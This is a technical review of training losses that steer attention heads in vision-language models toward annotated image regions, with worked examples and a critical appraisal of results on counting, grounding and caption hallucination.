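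Models that answer directly have no reasoning to supervise. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Wang and colleagues supervised the position that predicts the first token of the answer. Deng and colleagues averaged over the whole answer, and Jia and colleagues averaged over every position that represents a robot movement. None of these methods supervises the words of the question, but Kadir and Sonntag found that Qwen3-VL-8B takes in information from the image at those words. In such a model, a loss at the start of the answer may miss most of this process.

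### Choosing and combining the heads

None of the four methods used activation patching to choose heads. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki supervised all heads, and Jia and colleagues added new heads. Wang and colleagues ranked Qwen3.5-4B's heads by their attention to annotated boxes and supervised the top ten. They confirmed by ablation that the model depends more on the top four heads than on four random heads from the same layers.

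Deng and colleagues selected heads whose attention fell inside the mask and whose average raw attention score for visual tokens was high. The second criterion is questionable because a high average score doesn't mean that a head attends to the image. Adding the same number to all of a head's scores, including those for text, raises the average but leaves the attention weights unchanged.

Results conflict on how many heads to supervise. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki got better results from supervising all heads than from supervising five selected ones, while Deng and colleagues got better results from selected heads in the later layers than from all 448. The first comparison used only one task, counting the points where two lines cross, and five heads may have been too few.

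With more than one head, we also have to decide whether to average the attention maps or the losses. Suppose four heads have attention shares of 0.57, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. If we average their maps before computing the loss, the combined share is 0.15, the same as if each head had a share of 0.15. The loss then barely trains the three heads that miss the object. Under the first loss described below, the head at 0.57 gets about 25 times as strong a push toward the object as each of the others. If we compute a loss for each head and average the losses, the three heads at 0.01 get the stronger push.

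Esmaeilkhani and Latecki and Jia and colleagues both average the heads' attention maps. Wang and colleagues compute a separate loss for each head. Deng and colleagues average the heads' raw scores before the softmax, so every selected head gets the same gradient regardless of where it currently attends. Separate losses make sense when we have evidence that each head matters. If we are unsure which heads matter, averaging the maps may be safer because it leaves the network some freedom over which heads attend to the object.

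### Normalising over the image or over all tokens

A loss on the attention share changes where in the image the head attends but doesn't directly affect how much it attends to text. Jia and colleagues instead use the fraction of attention over all tokens that goes to the object, so their loss also pushes attention away from text.

The choice matters most when a model pays little attention to the image. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that visual tokens receive on average 10.9% of the last answer token's attention in LLaVA-1.5 and 2.3% in Qwen2.5-VL. At 2.3%, an object that receives 15% of the image attention receives only 0.35% of all attention. Moving all the image attention onto the object would raise this to 2.3%, and any further increase would have to take attention from text tokens. Heads that attend to both the question and the image might then lose information from the question.

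This is less of a risk in GuidedVLA, which keeps the original attention heads. Jia and colleagues copy the original attention weights into a second branch, supervise heads there, and add the branch's output to the original output.

Normalising attention over the image is the more cautious choice when supervising existing heads. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the amount of image attention was the problem in Qwen3.5-4B. They increased that amount in four localisation heads during generation, without changing how those heads distributed their attention within the image, and accuracy stayed the same.

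The drawback is that a head can reach a perfect share while putting almost none of its attention on the image. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) describes a related method, EASE, and acknowledges that EASE mainly supervises where attention falls within the image, not how much the output depends on the image.

### Three losses

Let $z_j$ be a head's raw score for visual token $j$, $p_j$ its attention weight after a softmax over the visual tokens, and $m$ the attention share, the sum of $p_j$ over the mask $M$. The gradient with respect to $z_j$ shows how each loss changes attention, since training lowers scores with positive gradients and raises scores with negative ones.

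**Mass loss.** The simplest loss is the negative logarithm of the attention share:

$$L_{\text{mass}} = -\log m, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{mass}}}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} -\,p_j\,(1-m)/m & \text{inside the mask} \\ p_j & \text{outside the mask} \end{cases}$$

Deng and colleagues use this form, and Jia and colleagues use the same formula with attention normalised over all tokens. A head that puts a 0.15 share of its attention on the kite's 36-token box has a loss of 1.90. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all 576 tokens has a share of 0.0625 and a loss of 2.77.

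The loss depends only on the total attention inside the mask, so a head can reach the minimum of zero by attending to a single patch of the kite's tail. Training increases the attention to each token in the mask in proportion to its current weight, so the tokens that already receive the most attention gain the most.

**KL loss.** The second option is to specify a target map $P$, with weights that sum to one, and measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between it and the head's attention:

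$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{p_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{KL}}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - P_j$$

The KL loss is zero only when the head's attention map matches the target exactly. If the target gives each of the kite's 36 tokens a weight of 1/36 and the head spreads its 0.15 evenly over them, the KL loss is 1.90, the same as the mass loss. If half the tokens share 0.14 and the other half share 0.01, the KL loss rises to 2.59 while the mass loss stays at 1.90, because only the KL loss penalises uneven attention inside the mask. Here the mass loss pushes the heavier tokens up 14 times as strongly as the lighter ones, while the KL loss pushes the lighter tokens up more strongly.

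The target can be non-uniform. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki blur a single marked point, or the centre line of a box, into the surrounding patches. EASE uses a Gaussian target, which is highest at the centre of the region and falls off smoothly. These targets rely on the useful evidence being in the middle of the box, which is wrong when the evidence is at the edge, such as a bicycle wheel or a hand holding something.

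**Contrast loss.** Localization-Head Alignment compares the object with a background set $B$ of equal size, drawn from tokens outside every annotated box. Let $b$ be the share of image attention on $B$, and let $r = m/(m+b)$ be the head's preference for the object. The loss is

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log r, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{contrast}}}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} -(1-r)\,p_j/m & \text{in the object} \\ (1-r)\,p_j/b & \text{in the background set} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

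If the kite gets 0.15 and the background set gets 0.05, the preference is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. Uniform attention gives a preference of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, regardless of the object's size. Because $r$ is a ratio, normalising over the image or over all tokens gives the same loss.

In this example, 504 tokens belong to neither set. They receive 80% of the head's image attention but get no gradient. The loss can therefore be close to zero even if the head puts only 1% of its image attention on the kite, as long as the background set gets much less.

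The table compares the three losses, with a uniform target for the KL loss.

| Attention to the image | Mass | KL | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all 576 tokens | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0.69 |
| 0.15 on the kite, evenly; 0.05 on the background set | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.29 |
| 0.15 on the kite, mostly on half its tokens; 0.05 on the background set | 1.90 | 2.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.15 on the kite, evenly; 0.001 on the background set; most of the rest on a sink | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.01 |
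| All on one token of the kite | 0 | Infinite | 0 |

The choice of background tokens also affects what the model learns from the contrast loss. In the first phase of training, Wang and colleagues used the background tokens closest to the object's centre. These make the comparison harder, but they are also the most likely to hold object information that the encoder has spread past the object's edge, so the loss may push attention away from useful tokens. In the second phase, they chose background tokens at random, which mostly avoids this problem.

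Jia and colleagues got better results with the mass loss, which lets attention settle anywhere on the object, than with a fixed Gaussian target. Deng and colleagues found that the mass loss made Qwen3-VL more accurate, while matching attention to the mask patch by patch left it less accurate than before fine-tuning. For the patchwise match they used cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as the KL loss when the target is fixed, as it is here.

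Esmaeilkhani and Latecki nevertheless report clear gains with the KL loss. Their narrow targets may explain the difference, because the KL loss and the mass loss are identical when the target is one token. They also trained and tested mostly on the same narrow tasks, such as pointing at an object, where the right target is unusually clear.

All three losses keep pushing attention onto the object until almost none is left for the regions defined as background in each loss. We could instead penalise the distance between $m$ and a target such as 0.5. Jia and colleagues replaced the mass loss with this kind of loss to test how much object attention a robot needs. In a VLM, it would leave the heads some attention for the rest of the scene.

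### Earlier losses on gradient-based explanations

Wang and colleagues trace attention supervision back to a 2016 translation system that learned from word alignments, and to later question-answering models that learned from maps of human attention. Other researchers supervised heat maps computed from gradients. *Improving Visual Grounding by Encouraging Consistent Gradient-based Explanations* (Yang, Kafle and colleagues, 2023) proposed one such loss, Attention Mask Consistency, and applied it to ALBEF, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image.

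They multiplied a layer's features by the gradient of the matching loss and kept the positive values, giving a heat map $A$ of the regions that affected the match. They then compared its values inside and outside an annotated region:

$$L_{\text{mean}} = \max(0,\ \bar{A}_{\text{out}} - \bar{A}_{\text{in}} + 0.1), \qquad L_{\text{max}} = \max(0,\ A^{\max}_{\text{out}} - A^{\max}_{\text{in}} + 0.5)$$

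The full loss is $0.2\,L_{\text{mean}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{max}}$. If the heat map averages 0.30 inside the region and 0.25 outside, $L_{\text{mean}}$ is 0.05. It reaches zero once the inside average exceeds the outside average by 0.1, so this loss has a stopping point, unlike the three attention losses.

Unlike an attention map, the heat map also reflects how the features affect the output. Training with it takes more computation because it has to differentiate through a gradient. Yang and colleagues also left out boxes smaller than 8% of the image, so their rule would exclude the kite's box, which covers 6%.

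### Setting the weight

Comparing the sizes of the two losses is a poor way to choose $\lambda$, because parameter updates depend on their gradients. A loss of 1.90 can have a small or large gradient with respect to the model's parameters.

The usual way to choose the loss weight is to try several values. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki tested six weights from 0.25 to 1.5 on the line-crossing task with Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy was highest at 1.0 (70.2%) and lowest at 0.25 (67.0%), a difference of about eight answers on a test set of roughly 240 images. Accuracy on this task doesn't seem to depend much on the weight within this range, so the result is weak evidence that 1.0 is the best choice.

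Localization-Head Alignment sets the weight from the gradients themselves in its first phase, which trains the model on its own correct answers. Wang and colleagues did this because the raw gradients of the two losses differed by orders of magnitude. At every update, they computed

$$\lambda = \rho\, f\, \frac{\lVert g_{\text{main}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{attention}} \rVert}$$

Here $g_{\text{main}}$ is the gradient of the main loss with respect to the query and key matrices, and $g_{\text{attention}}$ is the gradient of the attention loss. The double bars denote the length of a gradient, $\rho$ is 0.1, and $f$ is the fraction of responses in the batch that contain a fact token to supervise.

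Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main gradient has length 2.0, the attention gradient has length 0.004, and a quarter of the responses contain a fact token. The weight is then 0.1 × 0.25 × 2.0 / 0.004 = 12.5. The weighted attention gradient has length 12.5 × 0.004 = 0.05, or 2.5% of the main gradient. With a fixed weight of 1, it would be 0.2%.

The factor $f$ stops a few supervised responses from dominating a batch. Only 15 of the 65 training responses contained fact tokens (44 in total), so $f$ averaged about 0.23. As the heads improve, the attention gradient shrinks, but $\lambda$ grows to compensate, so the attention loss keeps affecting training about as strongly. This could amplify noise in a long training run, although Wang and colleagues trained for only 32 updates.

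The second phase uses reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of answers to each question, and training reinforces the correct ones. The attention loss has a fixed weight of 0.01 and applies only to correct answers. At the start of this phase, in groups containing both right and wrong answers, the norm of the reward gradient was about 18 times that of the attention loss's gradient. But the reward gradient raised the heads' preference for the object in some groups and lowered it in others, while the attention gradient raised it in every group where it was active. After 50 steps, the preference had risen from 0.76 to 0.86, compared with no change in a run without the attention loss. An attention loss with a small weight can therefore have a large effect on attention if its gradient consistently acts in the same direction.

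When the weight $\lambda$ is too large, the attention loss keeps falling while the main loss on held-out examples rises, and the model may write worse text or give answers in the wrong format. The right comparison is a second run on the same data with $\lambda = 0$. Deng and colleagues found that fine-tuning without any attention loss already lowered most of their benchmark scores, so a drop after training doesn't by itself mean the attention loss caused it.

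### Choosing which parameters to train

If every parameter can change, the network may lower the attention loss by altering features in earlier layers that other heads also use.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki limited this with LoRA, which freezes the language model's original matrices and trains small additions to them. They also froze the vision encoder but trained the projector. Jia and colleagues instead passed their added branch through a matrix that starts as all zeros, so at first the robot behaves exactly as before. Gradients from the main loss can't pass back through the zeros, so the attention loss starts training the branch's queries and keys before the main loss does.

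Wang and colleagues restrict the attention loss further. In the first phase, they train the attention matrices in three layers, which hold about 2.6% of the language model's parameters. The attention loss changes only the query matrices of the ten selected heads, while the main loss can change all the attention matrices in those layers, including the value and output matrices. In the second phase, both losses can change every parameter.

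Training only the queries has another advantage. The image comes before the question, so its keys can't depend on the question, and changing them could increase attention to the kite even when the question is about the umbrella. The query can depend on the question, so it can direct attention to the kite for one question and the umbrella for another. If the keys are also trained, using several questions about different objects in the same photograph would make it harder for the network to lower the loss through the keys alone.

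### Getting the attention weights out of the model

Most training code never stores the attention weights. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention process the tokens in blocks and keep only each head's output. To supervise attention, we can switch to a slower implementation that returns the full matrices, or recompute the weights we need from the queries and keys.

The slower implementation may be practical for LLaVA-1.5's short sequences, but it is much less practical for long ones. A 4K photograph takes about 8,100 visual tokens in Qwen3.5-4B. With another 3,900 text tokens, each head's attention matrix has 144 million entries, and storing the matrices of 128 heads takes about 37 gigabytes. During reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues kept FlashAttention for the model itself and recomputed the weights for ten heads at no more than 64 positions per answer. For the same sequence,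 that is at most 7.7 million weights.

The recomputed weights must include everything the model applies before the softmax, such as position encodings and the rule that blocks later tokens. An easy way to check them is to compare them with the weights from the slower implementation on one short example. The contrast loss needs even less recomputation because its ratio depends only on the scores of the object and background tokens.

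Some layers have no attention weights to supervise. In Qwen3.5-4B, only every fourth layer uses ordinary attention, so there are only 128 heads to choose from. The other layers compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state.

### Sinks

The mass loss can fall because a head stops attending to sink tokens, even if the head hasn't learned to prefer the object. Suppose a head in LLaVA-1.5 puts 66% of its image attention on four sink tokens in the sky and spreads the rest evenly. The kite's share is then 0.02 and the mass loss is 3.84. If training only removes the sinks and leaves the head's attention uniform, the kite's share triples and the loss drops to 2.77, but the kite still gets no more attention than an equally large region of ordinary background.

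The contrast loss is less sensitive to sinks because a sink matters only if it falls inside one of the two sets. A random background of 36 tokens would include a single sink outside the kite's box about one time in fifteen. A sink inside the box is worse for all three losses because it raises the share without adding information about the kite.

Attention can also move from the image to the text sink, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and a loss normalised over the image would not reflect this shift. Deng and colleagues measured total attention to the image before and after training and found only a slight fall. This total is worth tracking during training, along with the attention share and the preference over an equal background.

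### Tiny and inaccurate masks

The loss is more sensitive to misplaced masks when objects are small. With uniform attention, the mass loss pushes each of the kite's 36 tokens up by 0.026, but it pushes the token of a one-token object up by almost 1. If the projection is off by one column, the kite's box still includes 30 of its 36 tokens, but the one-token object is missed completely. If a plot of loss against object size shows that the loss falls for large objects and stays high for small ones, the small masks may be in the wrong place.

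The losses also respond differently to a mask that is too large. Suppose the kite's mask includes 36 extra tokens of sky. A head that attends only to the kite still has a mass loss of zero, whereas the KL loss with a uniform target reaches zero only if half the head's attention goes to the sky. This is why Deng and colleagues merge all of SAM 3's candidate regions for a phrase, preferring a mask that covers too much to one that misses part of the object. But they discard masks that cover more than 60% of the image, since these would provide very little training signal.

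If the mask covers the wrong object, every version of the loss trains the model to attend to that object. The attention loss may still fall normally on the training data, so the error shows only when we measure attention against a few hundred hand-checked masks.

### Loss of context

Many questions can't be answered from the named object alone. A model must look at both objects to tell whether the kite is flying above the umbrella, and at the whole photograph to tell whether the beach is crowded. Even a question about a single object may require its surroundings. Wang and colleagues tested this on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details, by giving models only the visual tokens inside the annotated box. Accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen3.5-4B and by 10 points for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

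For questions that involve several objects, we can use the union of their masks, as Wang and colleagues do during reinforcement learning. In the first phase, each fact token has its own mask, so the heads can attend to the kite while the model writes about it and to the umbrella afterward. *Attend to Evidence* warns that boxes may be unsuitable for questions about mood, style or the whole scene, and for these it is probably better to leave out the attention loss.

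A model that loses context should answer better about marked objects and worse about relations, backgrounds and scenes. In one example from Deng and colleagues, the trained model missed a blurred pet bed in the background that the original model had noticed. An average score can hide such losses if most test questions are about prominent objects.

### Questions about absent objects

If we ask about a balloon that isn't in the photograph, the mask is empty and the mass loss is infinite. Jia and colleagues prevent this by treating any value of $m$ below one millionth as one millionth, which caps the loss at 13.8. The capped loss has no gradient, so they also skip examples in which no target object is visible. Including them in the average would inflate the reported loss without helping to train the model.

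When masks are generated automatically, a segmentation model prompted with "balloon" may outline a kite in an image that has no balloon. The loss then trains heads to attend to the kite as if it were a balloon. Deng and colleagues reduce this risk by taking phrases only from text that describes the image.

Skipping these examples entirely creates a different bias. If every training question concerns an object that is present, the model may learn that whatever the user mentions is in the image. This would show up as more false "yes" answers on the POPE benchmark. Questions about absent objects should therefore stay in the training set, with only the main loss applied to them. With gradient-based weighting, these questions also lower $f$, so the attention loss gets less weight in batches that contain many of them.

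## Effects of attention supervision on question answering, counting and captions

Few researchers have used activation patching to find a model's important heads and then trained the model with an attention loss. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) did both for object counting in *Counting Circuits*. Others have ranked heads by attention or supervised every head. Compared with the same training without it, an attention loss has raised scores by zero to three points on broad benchmarks and by roughly 7 to 20 points on some narrow tasks. It is much less clear whether the change in attention causes these gains.

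### Counting dots

Che and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 784 heads in 28 layers. They used drawings, which are much easier to match than photographs. A clean image might show three black dots on a white canvas, while its corrupted partner shows five dots in an otherwise identical layout. The prompt asked for a number only, so the first output token contained the whole answer.

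They first inserted complete states from the corrupted run into the clean run, one layer at a time, for 100 pairs. In roughly the first 15 layers, replacing the visual tokens often switched the model's answer to the count from the corrupted run. After that, the effect of replacing the visual tokens dropped sharply, while the effect of replacing the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. This supports the simpler explanation of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' results, that the depth of the patched layer determines which tokens matter.

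They then patched each head's output and counted a head as important if this changed the logit difference by more than 0.05. They report that 43 heads passed. That number is somewhat doubtful, because the 20th head in their list of the top 20 scores 0.054, so the other 23 would all have to score between 0.050 and 0.054. The list is still useful because it shows where each head attends.

| Head | Effect on logit difference | Attention on the image | Attention share on the dots |
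|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.80 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Layer 26, head 24 | 0.79 | 30% | 0.01 |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.72 | 31% | 0.02 |
| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.52 | 94% | 0.13 |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.39 | 90% | 0.26 |
| Layer 19, head 17 | 0.10 | 94% | 0.48 |

The three strongest heads barely attend to the dots. Che and colleagues conclude that at least one of them collects a count that earlier layers already computed. Training such heads to attend to the dots would probably be pointless. Better candidates for supervision are the heads they call cross-modal routing heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, which attend to the image and pass on information about number.

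The median attention share across all 20 heads is 0.05. The canvas has 144 cells with at most one dot in each, so evenly spread attention would give a share of about 0.04 for five or six dots. On this task, most of the heads that matter therefore put barely more attention on the object than an even spread would. V-SEAM's positive heads, which put 84% of their attention inside the object's box, may be the exception.

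The attention loss in *Counting Circuits* averages the attention of all the heads in a layer and compares the average with a target that has a small Gaussian peak at each object's centre. The analysis of heads determines only which layers to supervise (layer 2 and layers 18 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B). The loss therefore covers all 168 heads in those six layers, including many with no measurable effect on counting. Che and colleagues describe the loss as supervising attention from image tokens. If this is literally correct, most of those tokens can't match the target, because an image token can't attend to objects that come later in the sequence.

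The training set had 8,000 drawings of dots and coloured polygons, with one to ten objects each. The tests used realistic generated images (SynReal), real photographs (PixMo-Count) and three general benchmarks of visual reasoning. Che and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SynReal | PixMo-Count | Average of three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.5% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
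| Ordinary fine-tuning on the drawings | 79.8% | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the attention loss | 82.3% | 63.3% | 59.5% |
| The same, with the counting heads adjusted at inference | 84.8% | 64.2% | 59.6% |

The full method improves counting by 8.4 points on average. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 4.6 of these, the attention loss for 2.1 and the adjustment at inference for 1.7. On the general benchmarks, the attention loss adds 0.4 points. These are averages over three training runs, but the tables don't show how much the runs varied. SynReal has only 180 images, so the 2.6 points that the attention loss adds there amount to about five images.

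The benefit also varies between models. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 24% to 75% on drawings of dots, but only from 31.9% to 32.6% on PixMo-Count. It seems to have learned to count dots without getting much better at counting objects in photographs.

*Counting Circuits* doesn't compare supervising all heads with supervising only the discovered ones, and we would need that comparison to judge whether patching helped. In the closest experiment, Che and colleagues applied the loss to one layer at a time, and they report consistent gains from the layers they had identified as important. They show attention maps before and after training for two drawings but don't measure the attention share, so we can't tell how much attention moved.

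One further experiment did supervise heads chosen directly by patching. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the colour or shape of a single polygon on a white canvas, and pushed the attention of the top 20 heads toward the polygon. The average on the general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points with or without the attention loss. They take this as evidence that practice in counting, unlike practice in recognition, transfers to other reasoning.

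The experiment is too easy to tell us much about supervising patched heads. Ordinary fine-tuning had already brought colour accuracy to 100% and shape accuracy to 99.8%, so the attention loss had almost no room to improve them. The images also show a single polygon on a white canvas, so there is no other object for the model to confuse it with. A photograph with a red kite and a blue umbrella would be a better test.

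### Thirty-two heads and invented objects

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, also looked for heads before training them, aiming to make LLaVA-1.5-7B mention fewer absent objects in its captions. They did not use an attention loss, so their method is not attention supervision, but they included a control that the studies of attention supervision lack.

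They generated captions for 200 COCO photographs and marked each object mention as correct or hallucinated. They then ranked all 1,024 heads by how much less attention each paid to the image around hallucinated words than around correct ones. They ablated heads one at a time, including some that the ranking had not shortlisted, and measured the change in the log probability of the hallucinated words. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effects, spread over 19 layers. Ablation is a causal test, but it isn't patching. The closest earlier work they cite, *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution and Intervention* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), found heads with causal mediation analysis, which is closely related to patching, and then fine-tuned them.

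Sandhu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter that could change only the queries, keys and values of the 32 heads. They trained it on pairs of captions for the same photograph, one written by a person and one in which the model had hallucinated an object. The loss raised the probability of the human caption relative to the model's own. Because the adapter could change the values, it could alter what the heads copied as well as where they attended.

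During caption generation, an additional rule lowers the logits of all object words whenever the 32 heads together put less than 8% of their attention on the image. The reduction is at most 0.8, enough to cut a word's odds by a little more than half.

The researchers measured hallucination in captions for 400 new photographs using CHAIR, which compares the objects mentioned in a caption with the photograph's annotations.

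| Method | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of object mentions | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61 words |
| Rule only | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62 words |
| Adapter only | 26.5% | 10.4% | 28 words |
| Adapter and rule | 23.0% | 9.6% | 30 words |

The captions also became half as long, and they mentioned 70% of the objects in the photographs, down from 78%. The human captions in the training pairs were short, so the adapter learned to be brief as well as accurate. A caption that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to include a wrong one.

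Sandhu and colleagues tried to separate these effects by giving every method the same limit on caption length. With a limit of 64 tokens, the share of captions containing hallucinations still fell from 28.0% to 21.5%, but the trained model's captions remained much shorter (28 words compared with 50).

The captions are closer in length when the original model is limited to 64 tokens and the trained model to 128, averaging 50 and 44 words respectively. At these limits, the trained model hallucinates in 21.5% of captions and 9.2% of object mentions, compared with 28.0% and 10.7% for the original. The difference in object mentions is within the original model's margin of error (8.6% to 12.7%). Training probably reduced hallucination, but by much less than the main comparison suggests.

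As a control, the researchers trained another adapter in the same way on 32 random heads, matched by layer and excluding the selected ones. On 200 other photographs, this adapter hallucinated in 40% of captions, no better than the original model, while the adapter trained on the selected heads hallucinated in 10%. The choice of heads therefore mattered for learning from these pairs.

That still doesn't show that the selected heads ground the captions better. An adapter on heads with large effects on the output has more influence over everything the model writes, including its length. The study doesn't report how long the random-head adapter's captions were. If they stayed at about 60 words, the control may mainly show that adapting the selected heads shortens captions more.

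The numbers also need checking. The selected-head adapter hallucinated in 10% of captions on the control photographs but in 26.5% on the main set, although the original model did about equally badly on both. With 200 photographs, a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, and Sandhu and colleagues don't explain it. They also used only one random set of heads.

### Localization-Head Alignment

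Wang and colleagues provide the most carefully matched comparisons. They ranked Qwen3.5-4B's 128 ordinary attention heads using 96 questions with annotated boxes, comparing each head's attention inside the box with its attention to other boxes of the same size. They didn't use patching or the correctness of the model's answers.

A test of the ranking used 1,396 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images from three benchmarks (V\*, HR-Bench 4K and TreeBench). Zeroing the top four heads reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 60.3%, while zeroing four random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 73.5%.

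Some of this difference arises because the model does not always finish its reasoning. With the top four heads removed, 327 responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, compared with 24 when random heads were removed. A second test avoided this problem by making the model choose an answer without reasoning. Zeroing eight selected heads lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8%, while zeroing random heads from the same layers left it unchanged. This test had only 95 questions, but it is better evidence that the heads matter for reading the image.

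The researchers first fine-tuned the model on its own correct responses, then trained it with reinforcement learning. They ran each phase with and without the attention loss.

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Accuracy | Test runs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning with the attention loss | 76.1% | 1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 2 |
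| Fine-tuning with the attention loss, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 76.1% | 2 |
| Fine-tuning with the attention loss, then a different reinforcement-learning setup without it | 75.7% | 2 |
| The same, with the attention loss in both phases | 76.6% | 2 |

The full method scores 2.5 points higher than the untrained model, but the matched comparisons are more informative. With identical reinforcement learning afterward, using the attention loss during fine-tuning adds 1.8 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.9). Keeping the loss during reinforcement learning adds another 0.9 points (95% interval −0.5 to 2.2), so that gain could be zero.

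These intervals reflect variation between questions but not between training runs, because Wang and colleagues trained each reinforcement-learning configuration only once. Even two test runs of the same trained model typically differed by about 15 answers, or 1.1 points. The gain of 1.8 points comes from a loss applied to just 44 words and remained after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. This effect is surprisingly large for such a small intervention, and someone should repeat the experiment with several random seeds before anyone relies on it.

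The first phase produced the clearer gain in accuracy, but the gain is harder to explain because this phase may have changed attention very little. After it, the heads' preference for the object over an equal background was 0.76 on a fixed set of correct responses. Wang and colleagues don't report the preference on those responses before training, but it was about 0.75 on another set of the untrained model's responses.

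The pattern is reversed in the reinforcement learning phase, where only the attention loss raised the preference, to 0.86. The change carried over to V\*, which the researchers did not use for training. On V\*, the heads' share of attention on the relevant object rose from 0.076 to 0.126. However, the accuracy gain in this phase is uncertain.

In a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, attention supervision again increased attention to the object but barely changed accuracy. This model answers without reasoning, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 30,000 annotated examples. When the model gave its answer, the share of attention inside the object's box was 0.56 after fine-tuning with the attention loss and 0.21 after ordinary fine-tuning. Both figures are inflated because they come from the five heads with the highest share on each question. Accuracy on V\* and TreeBench was 52.5% with the loss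 and 51.7% without it, a difference of about five questions out of 596.

After both models went through the same reinforcement learning, the gap in accuracy grew to 2.5 points (interval 0.3 to 4.7), although the attention shares had barely changed. About half of the final gap came from a drop in the accuracy of the model without the attention loss, from 51.7% to 50.5%. Better attention may have given reinforcement learning a better starting point, but other effects of the first phase could also have widened the gap.

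The gains are reassuring about loss of context, which should worsen answers about relations. In Qwen3.5-4B, the supervision loss in the first phase helped most with questions that combine several pieces of evidence, raising scores by 4.0 points on V\*'s spatial questions, 3.5 on HR-Bench questions about several objects and 3.4 on TreeBench's reasoning questions. Scores on TreeBench's perception questions fell by 2.4 points. The trained model also used 20% fewer tokens per response, which is a practical benefit even if the gain in accuracy turns out smaller.

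The paper and its appendices include no training run with random heads or random regions. The ablations show that the model uses the selected heads, but they don't show that these heads are the best ones to train. We also can't rule out that directing attention to arbitrary boxes during fine-tuning would have helped as much, for example by keeping the model from overfitting to its own responses.

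### The KL attention loss

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report much larger gains, mostly on narrow tasks. Their models count the points where a red and a blue line cross, decide whether a line connects two labelled nodes, give the coordinates of a red cell in a grid, and point to objects in photographs. For each task, they compared fine-tuning on next-token prediction with and without the KL loss.

| Task | LLaVA-1.5-7B: without → with KL loss | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: without → with KL loss |
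|---|---|---|
| Counting crossings | 49.1% → 55.7% | 62.6% → 70.2% |
| Following lines (yes/no) | 46.8% → 53.5% | 53.8% → 62.2% |
| Locating a grid cell | 20.4% → 40.8% | 28.6% → 44.9% |
| Pointing in photographs | 9.5% → 16.5% | 26.3% → 35.8% |

All eight comparisons show gains, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, although the paper gives no margins of error and some test sets are small. The grid task has only 576 images, with about a fifth for testing. On RefCOCO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B already scored above 86% on every part of the test, and the KL loss added only 0.6 to 0.8 points.

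Training Qwen2.5-VL on the grid task improved its pointing in photographs only when the training included the KL loss. Its score rose from 16.8% to 22.0% with the loss and fell to 16.1% without it.

For the task with crossing lines, the researchers divided the average attention on patches with crossings by the average on all patches. This ratio was below one both before training and after ordinary fine-tuning. Only the KL loss raised it above one, so the loss shifted attention toward the crossings as intended.

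Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at counting crossings from 47.6% to 62.6%, even though the crossings still received less attention than the average patch. Adding the KL loss raised accuracy by another 7.6 points. The model could therefore make most of this improvement without attending much to the crossings at the supervised position, perhaps because it had already collected information about them at earlier positions.

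The model trained with the KL loss also gets more information than the baseline. For counting crossings, the baseline is trained only on the correct number, while the target map also shows where each crossing is. Some of the gain could come from these extra labels, even if they were not supplied through attention. A fairer baseline would be trained to write out the coordinates of each crossing before giving the total. This objection is weaker for pointing, because the answer is itself a location and both models are trained on it. The gains on pointing are at least as large, which is the study's best evidence that supervising attention has a benefit beyond the extra labels.

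The loss also changed the visual tokens. After training with it, the vectors of the tokens at the crossings were 6% longer than in the original model for Qwen2.5-VL and 19% longer for LLaVA. Ordinary fine-tuning changed their length by 5% or less. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki regard this as a stronger representation of the relevant patches. But visual tokens can't depend on the question, so the model will emphasise crossings whatever the user asks, which is harmless only if the model is used just to count crossings.

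### Every head or a few?

These studies appear to conflict on how selective the supervision should be. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki tried several versions of the KL loss on the crossing-lines task with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| What the loss covers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary fine-tuning) | 62.6% |
| Layers 13 to 16, averaging the heads in each layer | 63.0% |
| Five selected heads | 64.8% |
| Last layer, averaging its heads | 65.4% |
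| Every head separately | 67.3% |
| Top four layers, averaging the heads in each layer | 68.7% |
| Every layer, averaging the heads in each layer | 70.2% |

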